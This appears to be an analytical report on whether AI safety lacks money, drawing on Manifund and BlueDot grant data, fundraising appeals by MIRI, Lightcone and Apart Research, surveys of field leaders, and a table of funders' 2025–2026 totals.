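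Manifund based its 2026 fundraising targets on how many regrantors it wanted. With $2 million, it could give 10 to 15 people $100,000 each and add to the budgets of those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it could give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others, a total of $4 million before any additions. A follow-up post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, proposed $50,000 budgets if the programme raised $2 million. The smaller budgets fit Manifund's argument that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This argument implies that each regrantor knows of only a few exceptional projects.

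The same appeal acknowledged a lack of good opportunities, even as people expected a lot of money from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and one of Manifund's regrantors, launched the Falcon Fund on the site in April 2026. By late September it had made five grants worth $140,000 and was renewing its call for proposals, offering $500,000 and promising decisions in about a week. At that point, the fund seems to have been looking for projects more than for money.

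### BlueDot's fast grants

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation for people entering AI safety, started making grants at scale in 2026. Its Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000. The application form takes about 15 minutes, and the average wait is five days. Its Career Transition Grants pay up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work, with an average wait of 12 days. Both programmes also cover biosecurity. The table compares the totals BlueDot had published by 1 November 2026 with Manifund's.

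| Programme | Period | Money | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund, all donors | 2025 | $5.9M | 144 projects | $41,000 |
| Manifund, all donors | January–October 2026 | $7.05M | about 167 projects | $42,000 |
| Manifund regrantors | April 2025–June 2026 | $2.0M | 146 grants | $14,000 |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | almost all 2026 | $3.5M | 1,181 grants | $3,000 |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | May–October 2026 | $5.65M | 95 grants | $59,000 |

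BlueDot made more grants in ten months than the LTFF did in nine years, although BlueDot's were much smaller on average. In 2025 it had made only 17, worth less than $10,000. Some of the growth came from fast, easy applications, and BlueDot's courses gave it a supply of potential applicants. But many of these people presumably could have used a small grant before 2026, and a count of requests to BlueDot in 2025 would have missed almost all of them.

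These totals don't include rejected applications, so they give neither an acceptance rate nor an estimate of how many good projects BlueDot turned down.

### How to sample expired proposals

A Manifund proposal that passes its deadline without reaching its minimum stays unfunded there, and outsiders can study it. Nobody seems to have published a count of such proposals in AI safety. A useful count would need several steps:

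1. List every AI safety proposal whose deadline fell in a given year, including those that reached their minimum, and draw a random sample. Choosing well-known cases would favour projects with many supporters.
2. Record the minimum, the goal, the sum offered and who offered it.
3. Classify the comments. An expired proposal that a knowledgeable regrantor praised is much better evidence of a missed opportunity than one on which nobody commented, since nobody may have read it.
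4. Look for later grants to the same person or project, and ask the proposer whether the work went ahead and who paid for it.

If 20 of 100 randomly sampled expired proposals had praise from a regrantor and no later funding, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to tell whether such failures are occasional or common.

Finding out whether a project later received funding is the hardest step. Manifund's *Trace*, a database launched in August 2026, covers more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion, but it itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. About 123 LTFF grants are missing from EA Funds' public records, and BlueDot's list of rapid grants had 851 entries when its stated total was 1,181. A researcher who relied on these records would wrongly classify some funded projects as unfunded,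 so the proposers' own answers matter.

The same project may also appear in several places. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, the LTFF and grantmaking.ai, a public platform for AI safety proposals. A proposal that expires on Manifund may therefore still be under consideration at Lightcone Commons.

### The nearest existing count

The grantmaking.ai platform ran a $1 million round in mid-2026, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and mostly public applications. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* lists three reviewers: Abramovitch, Gavin Leech of Arb Research and Ryan Kidd, who heads the training programme MATS. The round received 581 applications, of which the organisers screened out 143. The reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received an average of about $30,300 each.

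At least 58 endorsed applications therefore got nothing from the round. Funding them at the average grant size would have taken another $1.8 million. This is a more credible estimate of unmet need than the total of all 581 requests, because someone had read and approved of these projects. But an endorsement may have been weaker than a firm recommendation to fund, and some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere.

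The three experienced regrantors found far more projects they liked than $1 million would cover. Before the round, one of the organisers had told a prospective applicant that there seemed to be too much money and too few great applicants. The result doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a reviewer can endorse a project without thinking it great.

### Three public cases

Three proposals from 2025 illustrate what public comments can add. They are not a representative sample, and two appear here because regrantors funded them generously.

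The AI Safety Research Fund was a proposed nonprofit that would make small grants to new researchers and raise money outside effective altruism. Its founder, Jaeson Booker, sought at least $25,000 to begin, with a goal of $100,000. In the comments on Manifund's *The AI Safety Research Fund*, Abramovitch asked which important work existing funders were neglecting. Booker cited a survey in which researchers listed money as a bottleneck, and he named several organisations that had struggled to raise funds. Nanda asked whether Booker had any record as a grantmaker. Kidd agreed that the field would need more funders, but thought Booker should first help the ARM Fund or prove himself as a regrantor, because a new fund would face the same shortages of money and good grantmakers.

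This proposal would count as $100,000 of demand in a tally of requests, or $25,000 if the tally used the minimum. The comments show that several likely donors doubted the plan itself, which a private rejection would have hidden.

The magazine Asterisk proposed a fellowship for people who wanted to blog about AI. Nanda gave $60,000 and Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, gave $10,000. Nanda wrote that the project had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem", so he wasn't worried that better-informed funders had already rejected it. This is testimony from a knowledgeable donor that a good project lacked money, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

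Apart Research, which helps newcomers around the world publish safety research, warned that its funding would end in June 2025. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, $100,000 of it from one regrantor, Richard Ngo. Booker said that the LTFF had turned Apart down for lack of money and that Open Philanthropy had not replied in time. Without Ngo's grant, the proposal would have raised about $35,000, and an outsider might have concluded that donors had a low opinion of it.

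### What a public listing can hide

Donors also see one another's decisions. Evan Hubinger funded the first proposal from Timaeus, the research group that later got money from Lightspeed and the SFF. According to *Why self-fund your regranting*, two other regrantors then added money because he had endorsed it. Several offers on one proposal may therefore reflect only one independent judgement, and a project may fail solely because nobody backs it early. Booker worried that as a regrantor he would be tempted to choose grants that looked good to the others.

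People who post public proposals differ from other applicants. Those who haven't told their employer about a planned career change may prefer to apply privately, as may those doing sensitive policy work and the LTFF grantees who asked the fund not to report on them. We would learn little about these people from expired proposals on Manifund.

Proposers can also set their figures strategically. A low minimum makes them more likely to receive something, even if it covers only part of the plan, and a high goal lets a generous donor give more. The gap between the goal and the sum raised may therefore include money the proposer never expected. The minimum is usually a better measure of what the project needed, provided the proposer took it seriously.

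Finally, a listing may expire because the proposer got money from another funder and stopped looking. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that outsiders couldn't tell a fully funded project from one that needed $30,000 to survive another quarter. During its funding round, grantmaking.ai required applicants to report other funding they received. This explanation became more plausible in 2026, when a small project posted on Manifund could get money from BlueDot within days.

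## What nonprofits' fundraising appeals show

A Manifund proposal usually describes a single project, while an established nonprofit's public appeal covers its whole finances, including what it spends, what it has in the bank, what it would do with more, and often why its earlier funders now give less. Donors can later check whether the organisation grew, shrank or closed. But an appeal shows only how far an organisation's money falls short of its own plans, and those plans may not meet funders' bars.

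### Survival, reserves and expansion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mainly technical research until about 2022 and now campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and end it with $10 million in reserve. Its median forecast for 2026 spending was $8 million, so the reserve would cover 15 months without donations. MIRI needed the $6 million to have two years of spending in reserve.

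The next table applies the same calculation to other reserve targets and budgets.

| Reserve target | Gap at $7.1M a year | Gap at $8M a year | Gap at $10M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | none | none | none |
| 18 months | $0.7M | $2M | $5M |
| 24 months | $4.2M | $6M | $10M |

The $10 million in the last column matches MIRI's stretch goal, which would have paid for faster hiring and more experiments while keeping two years of reserves. A nonprofit's funding gap depends on its reserve target, just as a fund's gap depends on its funding bar. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a smaller research group, aims for only 12 months of reserves, and by that standard MIRI had no gap.

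MIRI argued that two years of reserves would let it hire people for long projects and spend less time on fundraising. It also said it was unsure whether to add one or two people to its communications team or many more, partly because it did not know what it could afford. The projects at risk were therefore mostly ones it had not started.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which had run Lightspeed Grants, was much closer to closing when it appealed a year earlier. It had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month's costs, and expected to need $3 million over the next 12 months. Its yearly costs were $4.45 million, and it expected to earn $2.55 million by renting out Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley. It needed to cover the remaining $1.9 million, plus an extra mortgage payment of $1 million due in March. The organisation said it would probably have had to close or make very deep cuts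 if it had raised less than $2 million.

The case for funding a nonprofit to prevent its closure is different from the case for funding its growth. One donor gave Lightcone $3,000 but thought that money beyond the roughly $3 million it needed to avoid large cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Lightcone also listed things it would build with more money, such as AI tools for people writing and reasoning about research. Adding their cost to the $3 million would have increased the funding gap without making closure more likely.

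Some appeals concern only growth. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million, although the group already had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. It was hiring, had strong candidates, and thought a lack of money might force it to take on fewer researchers than it wanted. If the appeal failed, Forethought would lose the work of those extra researchers. A donor could estimate the value of that work by assessing the last few candidates it would hire.

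A donation can also be too small for an organisation to use. Arkose, which holds calls with senior researchers to help them contribute to AI safety, asked for $200,000 to operate for another year. It wanted only funding that covered at least the minimum it needed to be viable, so half of that sum might have paid for no work.

Apart Research, in the 2025 appeal that Richard Ngo supported on Manifund, instead gave donors four levels:

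- $120,000 would keep its position in the field and let it expand its automated tools, but it would have to cut staff and all its programmes.
- $238,700 would continue its research and events for three months.
- $477,400 would last until the end of the year.
- $954,800 would pay for 12 months and eight full-time staff.

The three higher levels cover the same budget of about $80,000 a month for different lengths of time. Donors can see from them how long a gift would last, but not whether Apart could have continued its best programmes with four people.

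### What happened after five appeals

The next table compares five appeals. Its amounts include matching money where the organisation counted it in the total.

| Appeal | Goal | Raised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, late 2024 | well over $1M a year | not given | Closed in August 2026 with about $3.7M left |
| Lightcone, winter 2024–25 | $3M, with $2M needed to survive | over $2.1M when the appeal ended | Continued; donations over the year covered its 2025 costs |
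| Apart Research, spring 2025 | $954,800 | $135,000 on Manifund, plus gifts elsewhere | About four full-time staff by November |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6M, with a stretch goal of $10M | $3.4M by the deadline | Passed $6M in January, then received another $10M |
| Lightcone, winter 2025–26 | $2M, with $1.4M needed to survive | $1.46M on one donation page by June | Still operating in mid-2026 |

MIRI missed its fundraising deadline but reached its goal soon afterwards. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to meet the goal, and Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million. MIRI received about $16.3 million in total, almost three times what it had asked for. Because of the shortfall in December, it had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money.

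On 31 December, MIRI's appeal showed a gap of more than $2.5 million. A donor who concluded that MIRI's plans would go unfunded would have been wrong. But the January gifts don't show that the gap was imaginary, because MIRI had not known they were coming and would have had to make its hiring decisions without them.

Lightcone's first appeal also looked less successful at its deadline than it did later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation, expected some difficulties because it had fallen short of $3 million. Donations over 2025 almost exactly covered that year's net costs of $3.1 million, which included the late mortgage payment. Even so, Lightcone launched another appeal the following winter and again warned that it might close. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows donations of $1,457,155, about $57,000 above the level at which Lightcone expected to shut down, though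 gifts made through other channels may have raised the total.

Apart is the clearest case of an organisation that shrank. It had budgeted for eight full-time staff in spring 2025 and had about four in November. The drop is consistent with Apart's warning in its appeal that its money would run out in June and that too little funding would break up its team. But lack of money was probably not the only reason. Apart also changed its chief executive around this time, and the departing one was building a for-profit sister company. In a reply to a donor on Manifund, Apart described a wider reorganisation.

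Apart Research's smaller team ran five research hackathons between June and November, the largest with more than 1,000 participants. A leading AI conference accepted one of its papers for the main programme, and Apart said it would have had two accepted with more capacity. It also said it could not support all the qualified people who wanted to join its longer programmes, and it was seeking $270,000 for three new staff. This account is better evidence about unfunded work than the original request for $954,800 because it shows what Apart could not do after the cuts.

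The LTFF's closure, with cash still in hand, is a reminder that closing doesn't prove a lack of money.

### Why earlier funders gave less

An organisation that has lost its funders has to explain why, since a new donor should be cautious if they stopped because the work was poor. If they stopped for another reason, the organisation may be an unusually good use of money, because funders who think well of it can no longer pay.

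Lightcone argued that it was in the second position. It had relied on three large sources, and each had changed for a reason that Habryka considered mostly unrelated to its quality:

- **FTX's charitable fund** no longer existed. Lightcone had returned about half of the money it received from the fund and had spent a further 15% on legal fees.
- **Good Ventures** no longer accepted recommendations from Open Philanthropy to fund Lightcone. This was part of its withdrawal from certain areas, and Habryka believed that concern for Moskovitz's reputation was also involved.
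- **The SFF** still supported Lightcone, but about half of its evaluators usually had to stand aside because they were friends with the staff. Jaan Tallinn had also helped to pay for a legal settlement with FTX's estate, and in return he would hold back half of any future grant until this added up to $1.29 million.

Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had access to only a sixth of its former funding. It had lost two of its three sources, which removed two-thirds of the money, and half of the remaining third would go towards the settlement. If SFF evaluators recommended $1 million, Lightcone would receive $500,000.

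Outsiders can confirm FTX's collapse and Good Ventures' change of scope from public information. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on grants to Lightcone later wrote that LessWrong, the forum Lightcone runs, had been strongly positive for AI safety. His comment was about the forum and a related site for alignment research, so it doesn't establish the value of the conference venue. Habryka's broader claim that none of the earlier funders had come to think less of Lightcone depends mainly on his own conversations.

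Apart Research gave mixed reasons for its funding shortfall. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a small donor asked whether it had lost large grants, why it had no reserve and whether it had hired too quickly. Apart replied that its application was the second-highest-rated for the LTFF manager who handled it, but that the LTFF rejected it because it asked for more than the fund could afford. Open Philanthropy had given less than Apart hoped and, in Apart's opinion, had not looked at its work in enough depth.

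Apart also accepted some of the blame. Its funding had grown each year from 2022 to 2024, and it had planned as though this would continue. It had not followed the finances of the funders it depended on, and it had assumed that good past results would bring future grants. It thought it might have been wiser to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. These admissions make the rest of its account more believable, but they also suggest that expanding too early contributed to the crisis. This can cause an organisation to run out of money even when funders pay for every project they would have approved at the start.

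In its reply, Apart said that it could raise money for specific research projects fairly easily, from companies and several foundations. It had trouble paying for the organisation as a whole and for training new researchers, which in its view depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the SFF. The total amount of AI safety grants would not show this problem, because a nonprofit usually can't spend a restricted research grant on staff who organise hackathons.

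### What a matching pledge does to a total

MIRI's $3.4 million included $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In an SFF matching pledge, a funder in one of the SFF's rounds promises to match outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit. MIRI's pledge offered $1 for every $1 donated. The SFF hopes that these pledges will encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on a single source.

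MIRI described its total as 56.7% of its $6 million goal. That total included a $1.6 million match from the SFF, which would have been the same whether the goal was $3.2 million or $10 million. Excluding the match, donors gave $1.8 million, or 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI had hoped to raise from them.

The match rate matters too. The SFF offered Lightcone only 12.5 cents per dollar in its 2025–26 appeal, on donations of up to $2.6 million. If an organisation announces a total of $2 million, including any match, donors gave all of it if there was no match, about $1.78 million at Lightcone's rate, $1 million at MIRI's, and $0.67 million if the SFF added $2 for every $1. Totals are therefore a better way to compare how much support organisations have once the match is subtracted.

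A match also affects when people give and how much. MIRI's donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from then until the deadline. The late donations also secured $1.09 million of the matching pledge, so the last week brought in about $2.4 million, or 70% of the final total. Earlier in December, a reader of the appeal saw a total of $547,024, half of it matching money, and asked why MIRI was struggling. Donors eventually gave more than six times what they had given by that point, so a total from the middle of a campaign is poor evidence of a shortage.

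In January, MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in donations, almost exactly the amount needed to claim the whole matching pledge. Late cheques and other payments brought the total to $1.8 million. Many donors may have cared more about securing the match than about reaching the $6 million goal. If so, the December shortfall partly reflects the size of the pledge, and a larger pledge might have raised more even if MIRI's needs were the same.

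Like Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF, the pledge may not have added money to the field. It did reflect a judgement of quality, because SFF evaluators had already examined MIRI. If they would otherwise have recommended an ordinary grant of $1.6 million, the match made MIRI's income less certain and let donors decide how much of that money MIRI received.

### Zvi's yearly nonprofit reviews

Donors can compare an organisation's own account with an outsider's. Zvi Mowshowitz, the SFF evaluator who has written about its rounds, published guides in 2024 and 2025 to nonprofits he thought deserved donations. In mid-2026, he said in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he planned a third edition soon. His entries describe each group's work and leaders, and briefly rate how much money it needs and how confident he is in it. Unlike an organisation's appeal, they draw on his experience of reading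 many competing applications and choosing among them.

His ratings are not estimates of a funding gap. He rated Lightcone's need as high and made it his top choice in any category. He thought it could use more than ten times its yearly cost of about $3 million and still produce excellent results. Lightcone was asking for a tenth of that. The larger figure would include paying off the mortgage, buying nearby buildings and opening further venues, so it reflects room for growth rather than what Lightcone needed to continue.

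Zvi disclosed several conflicts of interest. He was on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation, he publishes on LessWrong, and he had long-standing relationships with the people involved. In 2026 he agreed to evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, which pays evaluators 2% of the money that follows their recommendations. The first round has about $20 million, so the evaluators could share about $400,000. He agreed to this after the 2024 and 2025 reviews, but the fee is a reason to read later ones carefully.

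The guides also cover a narrow selection of groups. Zvi wrote them after taking part in SFF rounds, so he was more likely to know organisations that had applied to the SFF and passed its first filter. He also had limited time for each group. In 2026, evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on a round with more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Zvi said he always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and already knew many of the groups, but still felt short of time.

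He nevertheless thought the opportunities in 2026 were much better than before, and would have been happy to direct vastly more money than the round had. As an evaluator with a fixed budget, he had less reason to exaggerate than the applicants. His opinion suggests that good organisations remained after a large round, but it is much less useful for estimating how many.

### When urgency is informative

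Habryka has warned new donors that applicants have an incentive to promote themselves aggressively, and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation can use. The same warning applies to his own appeals. A group that calls its situation an emergency will probably raise more than one that says it would like a larger reserve. Once donors respond, nobody can find out whether the group would have closed without the donations. By 2026, one reader of Zvi's announcement had the impression that Lightcone was always close to bankruptcy and wondered why a group that helps others fund projects couldn't secure its own funding.

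Donors may also pay for something that a larger funder would have covered. The anonymous gift to MIRI, for example, was meant to complete the $6 million goal. If other people had given $1 million more in December, the anonymous donor might have given $1 million less, leaving MIRI's budget unchanged. Moskovitz's gift made the December donations even less important, unless the fundraiser's success helped persuade him to give.

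Cuts and closures are better evidence of a real shortage than fundraising goals. It is easy to state a need, but an organisation with enough money would seldom cut its work or close just to impress donors. Lightcone reduced its spending from about $8 million a year to about $3 million during 2023, and Apart lost about half of the team it had budgeted for. A public warning of a shortage is also stronger evidence than a goal, because employees may respond by looking for safer jobs and partners may make other plans.

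How much a deadline reveals depends on whether something happens when it passes. Lightcone faced a mortgage payment in March, and Apart's funding ended in June. MIRI's 31 December deadline mattered for the SFF match, but MIRI had more than a year of reserves and could keep accepting money afterwards.

Even a painful cut doesn't show that the lost work was above a funder's bar. Lightcone may have cut its weakest projects first, and some of Apart's growth may have been a mistake. To judge whether good work went unfunded, we would need to know what each organisation stopped doing and how an informed funder would have scored it. Apart's missing conference paper is a small example of a helpful detail.

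The organisations that publish appeals are also unusually visible. Lightcone asked for money on a forum it runs, and two of MIRI's leaders had just published a bestselling book. Apart had trained thousands of people, yet it had raised only $346 on Manifund when the donor posted the questions about its finances, before Ngo's gift arrived. A small group with no audience may let its staff go when a grant ends, without appealing publicly. To find such cases, a researcher could check which organisations that received grants in 2022 still exist, starting with those that never made a public appeal.

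## What surveys and landscape reports show

Public appeals come mostly from organisations with an audience. A survey can reach people who never make one. A landscape report adds up grants from many funders, so it covers much more than one organisation's budget.

In surveys, researchers and organisers can report projects that stopped for lack of money, and funders and field leaders can describe projects they wanted to support but couldn't. Landscape reports list only the grants that funders made, so their totals don't show whether the funding gap grew or shrank. Total giving to AI safety was perhaps $566 million in 2025 and may reach $1.85 billion in 2026. If all the projects above some funding bar cost $600 million in 2025 and $2.2 billion in 2026, the gap would grow from $34 million to about $350 million even though spending more than tripled. If they cost $1.5 billion in 2026, there would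 be no gap that year.

Survey counts also need a bar for project quality. Someone can truthfully name money as their main obstacle even if every funder considers their project harmful. Counting that person alongside people with excellent projects only measures how many people want money, much like counting applications to an open call.

### Surveys before 2025

In 2023, the year of the LTFF's shortage, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied. One of the main questions was which talent AI safety was most "bottlenecked by", which assumes a shortage of people, and they asked no matching question about money. When they asked what was going badly in the field, the answers included "too much funding".

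That is very weak evidence against a shortage. Respondents hadn't voted on each other's suggestions, so the organisers compared the answers to a brainstorm, and they didn't say how many people had complained of too much money. They had written to staff at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, few of whom would have needed a $30,000 stipend. They also advised readers to treat the results as the opinions of experts whom experienced CEA employees knew well.

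About 125 alignment researchers answered a larger online questionnaire in 2024, mostly after seeing posts on two forums. The company running it promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. One respondent, who wasn't sure of qualifying as an alignment researcher, filled it in largely for the donation after seeing it on the message board of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose own funding was in doubt. About 80% of the sample already had funding for their work. Respondents could say a good deal about which research looked promising, but they were unlikely to include people who had failed to get a grant and left the field.

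The most useful survey question about money comes from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, which covers 25 people at an annual meeting of leaders of effective altruism organisations. Thirty-nine people attended, according to the organisers' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024), so about two-thirds answered. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked them to imagine a very large new funder offering a one-year grant. The funder would support each organisation until its next dollar was "less than half as cost-effective as it is now", and respondents were asked how much it should give.

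The answers totalled $86.25 million, with a mean of $7.84 million and a median of $5 million, which implies 11 organisations. If all 11 had given the median answer, the total would have been $55 million; a few large answers account for much of the difference. Rethink Priorities averaged answers from colleagues at the same organisation and excluded one very high answer from someone who would have passed the money on to similar groups.

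Each organisation answers this question using a bar based on its own work. Suppose one group does 10 units of good with its next $1,000 and another does 4. The first would stop accepting money when another $1,000 did only 5 units of good, and the second when it did only 2. The second group's reported need would therefore include some spending that does less than half as much good as anything the first would accept. The total also counts every dollar equally, including those that do less good. If cost-effectiveness falls in a straight line to half its starting level, the $86.25 million would do as much good as about $65 million spent at the organisations' current cost-effectiveness.

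There are stronger reasons not to use the figure for AI safety. The respondents ran organisations that build the effective altruism movement, and Rethink Priorities did not work out how much of the money would have gone to AI. The organisers chose attendees with branding and funding decisions in mind, and some were there because they worked in fundraising. Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey.

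### People or money?

In the same survey, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese explains why asking whether a field lacks talent or money can be misleading. He suggests asking instead whether the field would be better off with one more talented person or with that person's salary, say $100,000. If the money would help more, money is scarcer. He adds that the answer depends on how talented the person must be, because a higher standard makes talent look scarcer.

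Rethink Priorities asked leaders a similar question, about how much money would make up for leaving a role empty because they couldn't find a suitable person. The average answer was $272,222 for a typical junior role and $1.45 million for a senior one. By McAleese's test, people were scarcer than money. But the same leaders also said they could use $86 million more. An organisation can need both people and money, especially if it needs the money to hire.

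The result also changes with the quality of the candidate. The median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000. Rethink Priorities thought this might be about what it costs to make the hire, which would mean money and talent were roughly in balance for these candidates. Some respondents found the questions too difficult, and answers often differed by a factor of 100 or more, so the averages are rough.

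### Newer surveys ask about other things

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2024 question about money, although several asked about related subjects. In a 2025 survey of specialists in AI reliability and security, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one research direction as both important and tractable, which suggests that funders had worthwhile directions to choose from. But funding a direction also requires a capable team, and the specialists did not rate teams or proposals.

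In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations were extremely selective in hiring because they lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones. MATS set out to study hiring and skills, so its interviews are better evidence about which people were scarce than about whether people were scarcer than money.

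Interviews are also hard to turn into percentages. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 conversations with experts, warns that those who didn't express an opinion did not necessarily disagree with those who did, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. If five of 17 people mention money unprompted, for example, we can't conclude that the other 12 think funding is adequate.

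The 59 respondents to a February 2026 survey were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk, and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The published summary lists "Talent, not funding" among the attendees' areas of broad agreement. This came from memos that attendees had written for the event, though it is easy to mistake for a survey result. The survey questions covered the level of risk, the arrival of highly capable AI, and which problems and types of work should get more or fewer resources.

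The question about resources was ambiguous. One critic pointed out that some respondents might have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one problem meant less for another, while others might have wanted to expand everything. "Resources" can also mean staff and attention, not only money. The critic thought the invited group represented only about 30% of thinking on these risks and had read memos promoting some of the priorities it then endorsed. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

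The belief that people are scarcer than money appears in sources from 2023 to 2026 and may still be right. Some of the evidence concerns what programmes did. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and still leave places empty. This finding comes from the reviewer's own research, which was unpublished at the time. A programme with empty places probably has enough money to fill them, though it may lack mentors.

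These sources are less independent than they look. CEA helped produce the 2023 and 2024 surveys and ran the 2026 summit. The reviewer warned that the hiring evidence came mainly from a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. Staff at these organisations are well placed to notice a lack of experienced colleagues, but less likely to meet people who never received a first grant.

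The attendees also change from year to year. Leaders at the 2024 forum were less favourable to promoting AI safety above other effective altruism ideas than leaders at the 2023 forum, by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities noted that this might be because the organisers invited different people. A change in how many leaders complain about money could have the same cause.

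### When 60% name funding

Suppose 200 people answer a survey and 120 of them (60%) name funding as their main obstacle. Grant programmes recruited 160 of the respondents through their mailing lists, and employers recruited the other 40. But only 20% of people in the field depend on grants, and 80% have jobs.

If 112 of the 160 grant applicants (70%) and 8 of the 40 employees (20%) named funding, the estimate for the whole field is

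0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

The headline figure is twice as high because applicants make up 80% of the sample but only 20% of the field.

Organisers often publish only the overall result. The 120 people who named funding could then all be applicants, which would mean that 75% of applicants and no employees named it, and the figure for the field would be 15%. Or they could be all 40 employees and 80 of the applicants, and the figure for the field would be 90%. A reader who knows only the 60% and how the organisers recruited people can't tell whether funding is the main obstacle for a small minority of the field or for almost everyone.

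Even a representative 60% would not measure a funding gap, because it counts people rather than money. Someone who needs $5,000 counts the same as someone who needs $500,000, and a good project counts the same as a bad one. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Asked "What is your main obstacle?", a respondent who lacks both a mentor and a salary has to choose one, while almost everyone is likely to say yes to "Would more funding help?"

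A better survey would ask applicants what they proposed, how much they requested, who rejected them and what they did next. It would ask funders how much more they would have granted in the past six months at a specific bar, such as the previous year's. The LTFF came close to answering this in August 2023, when it estimated the cost of funding everything above bars of 2.0 and 2.5.

### Estimates of total spending up to 2024

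McAleese's overview, updated in January 2025, collects several early estimates. CEA put spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the effective altruism movement's share at about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing AI risk in 2020. For later years, McAleese added up grants from the main funders' databases, subtracting Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF to avoid counting the same money twice.

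He counted research aimed at severe risks from advanced AI and left out work on subjects such as privacy, fairness and employment. A wider definition would make the total larger and less certain. He estimated the value of safety work at four AI companies by multiplying the estimated size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For universities, the range was $220,000 to $64 million. The lower figure covers only academics in the effective altruism movement, and the upper one includes contributions from other academics.

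One reader combined these and other figures into a total of $189 million. This included $30 million a year from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received a very large gift of cryptocurrency, but the reader doubted that the institute would spend nearly that much in 2024. The total was therefore partly an estimate of what funders had rather than what they gave.

Estimates of AI safety funding in 2024 vary widely. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's funding for that year at $63.6 million, whereas Coefficient Giving's own later figure was $168 million. The later figure probably covers more kinds of work and includes grants that were not yet in the public database. McAleese estimated that $13.2 million of the $19.86 million the SFF distributed in its main round was for AI safety. The SFF now puts its total for 2024, across all causes, at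 $41 million.

Coefficient Giving's own figures show a sixfold increase, whereas comparing McAleese's $63.6 million with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 gives a sixteenfold one.

### The 2026 funder table

Manifund's funder bulletin has the most recent estimates and includes several large funders that have not appeared in the evidence so far. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports other causes. The Astralis Foundation supports safety work in Asia and Europe, and Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academic research. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026.

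The table follows the edition of 1 November 2026, with totals added.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | the funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | the most it plans to give, across several causes |
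| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | money it plans to "mobilize" |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | results of the main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10M | €50M pledged over three to seven years |
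| Manifund | $6M | $8M | ten months of donations, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund, with the LTFF | $1.2M | $4M | the LTFF's remaining cash |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row, and gives two examples. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. A third case is the LTFF, which put at least $2 million of its last money into Lightcone Commons. Even if all of BlueDot's expected $11 million came from Coefficient Giving, these three overlaps would add up to about $17 million in 2026, or 1% of the total, so Manifund is right that they hardly matter overall. They matter more for small grants, since BlueDot, Manifund and the LTFF's successor together account for only $23 million.

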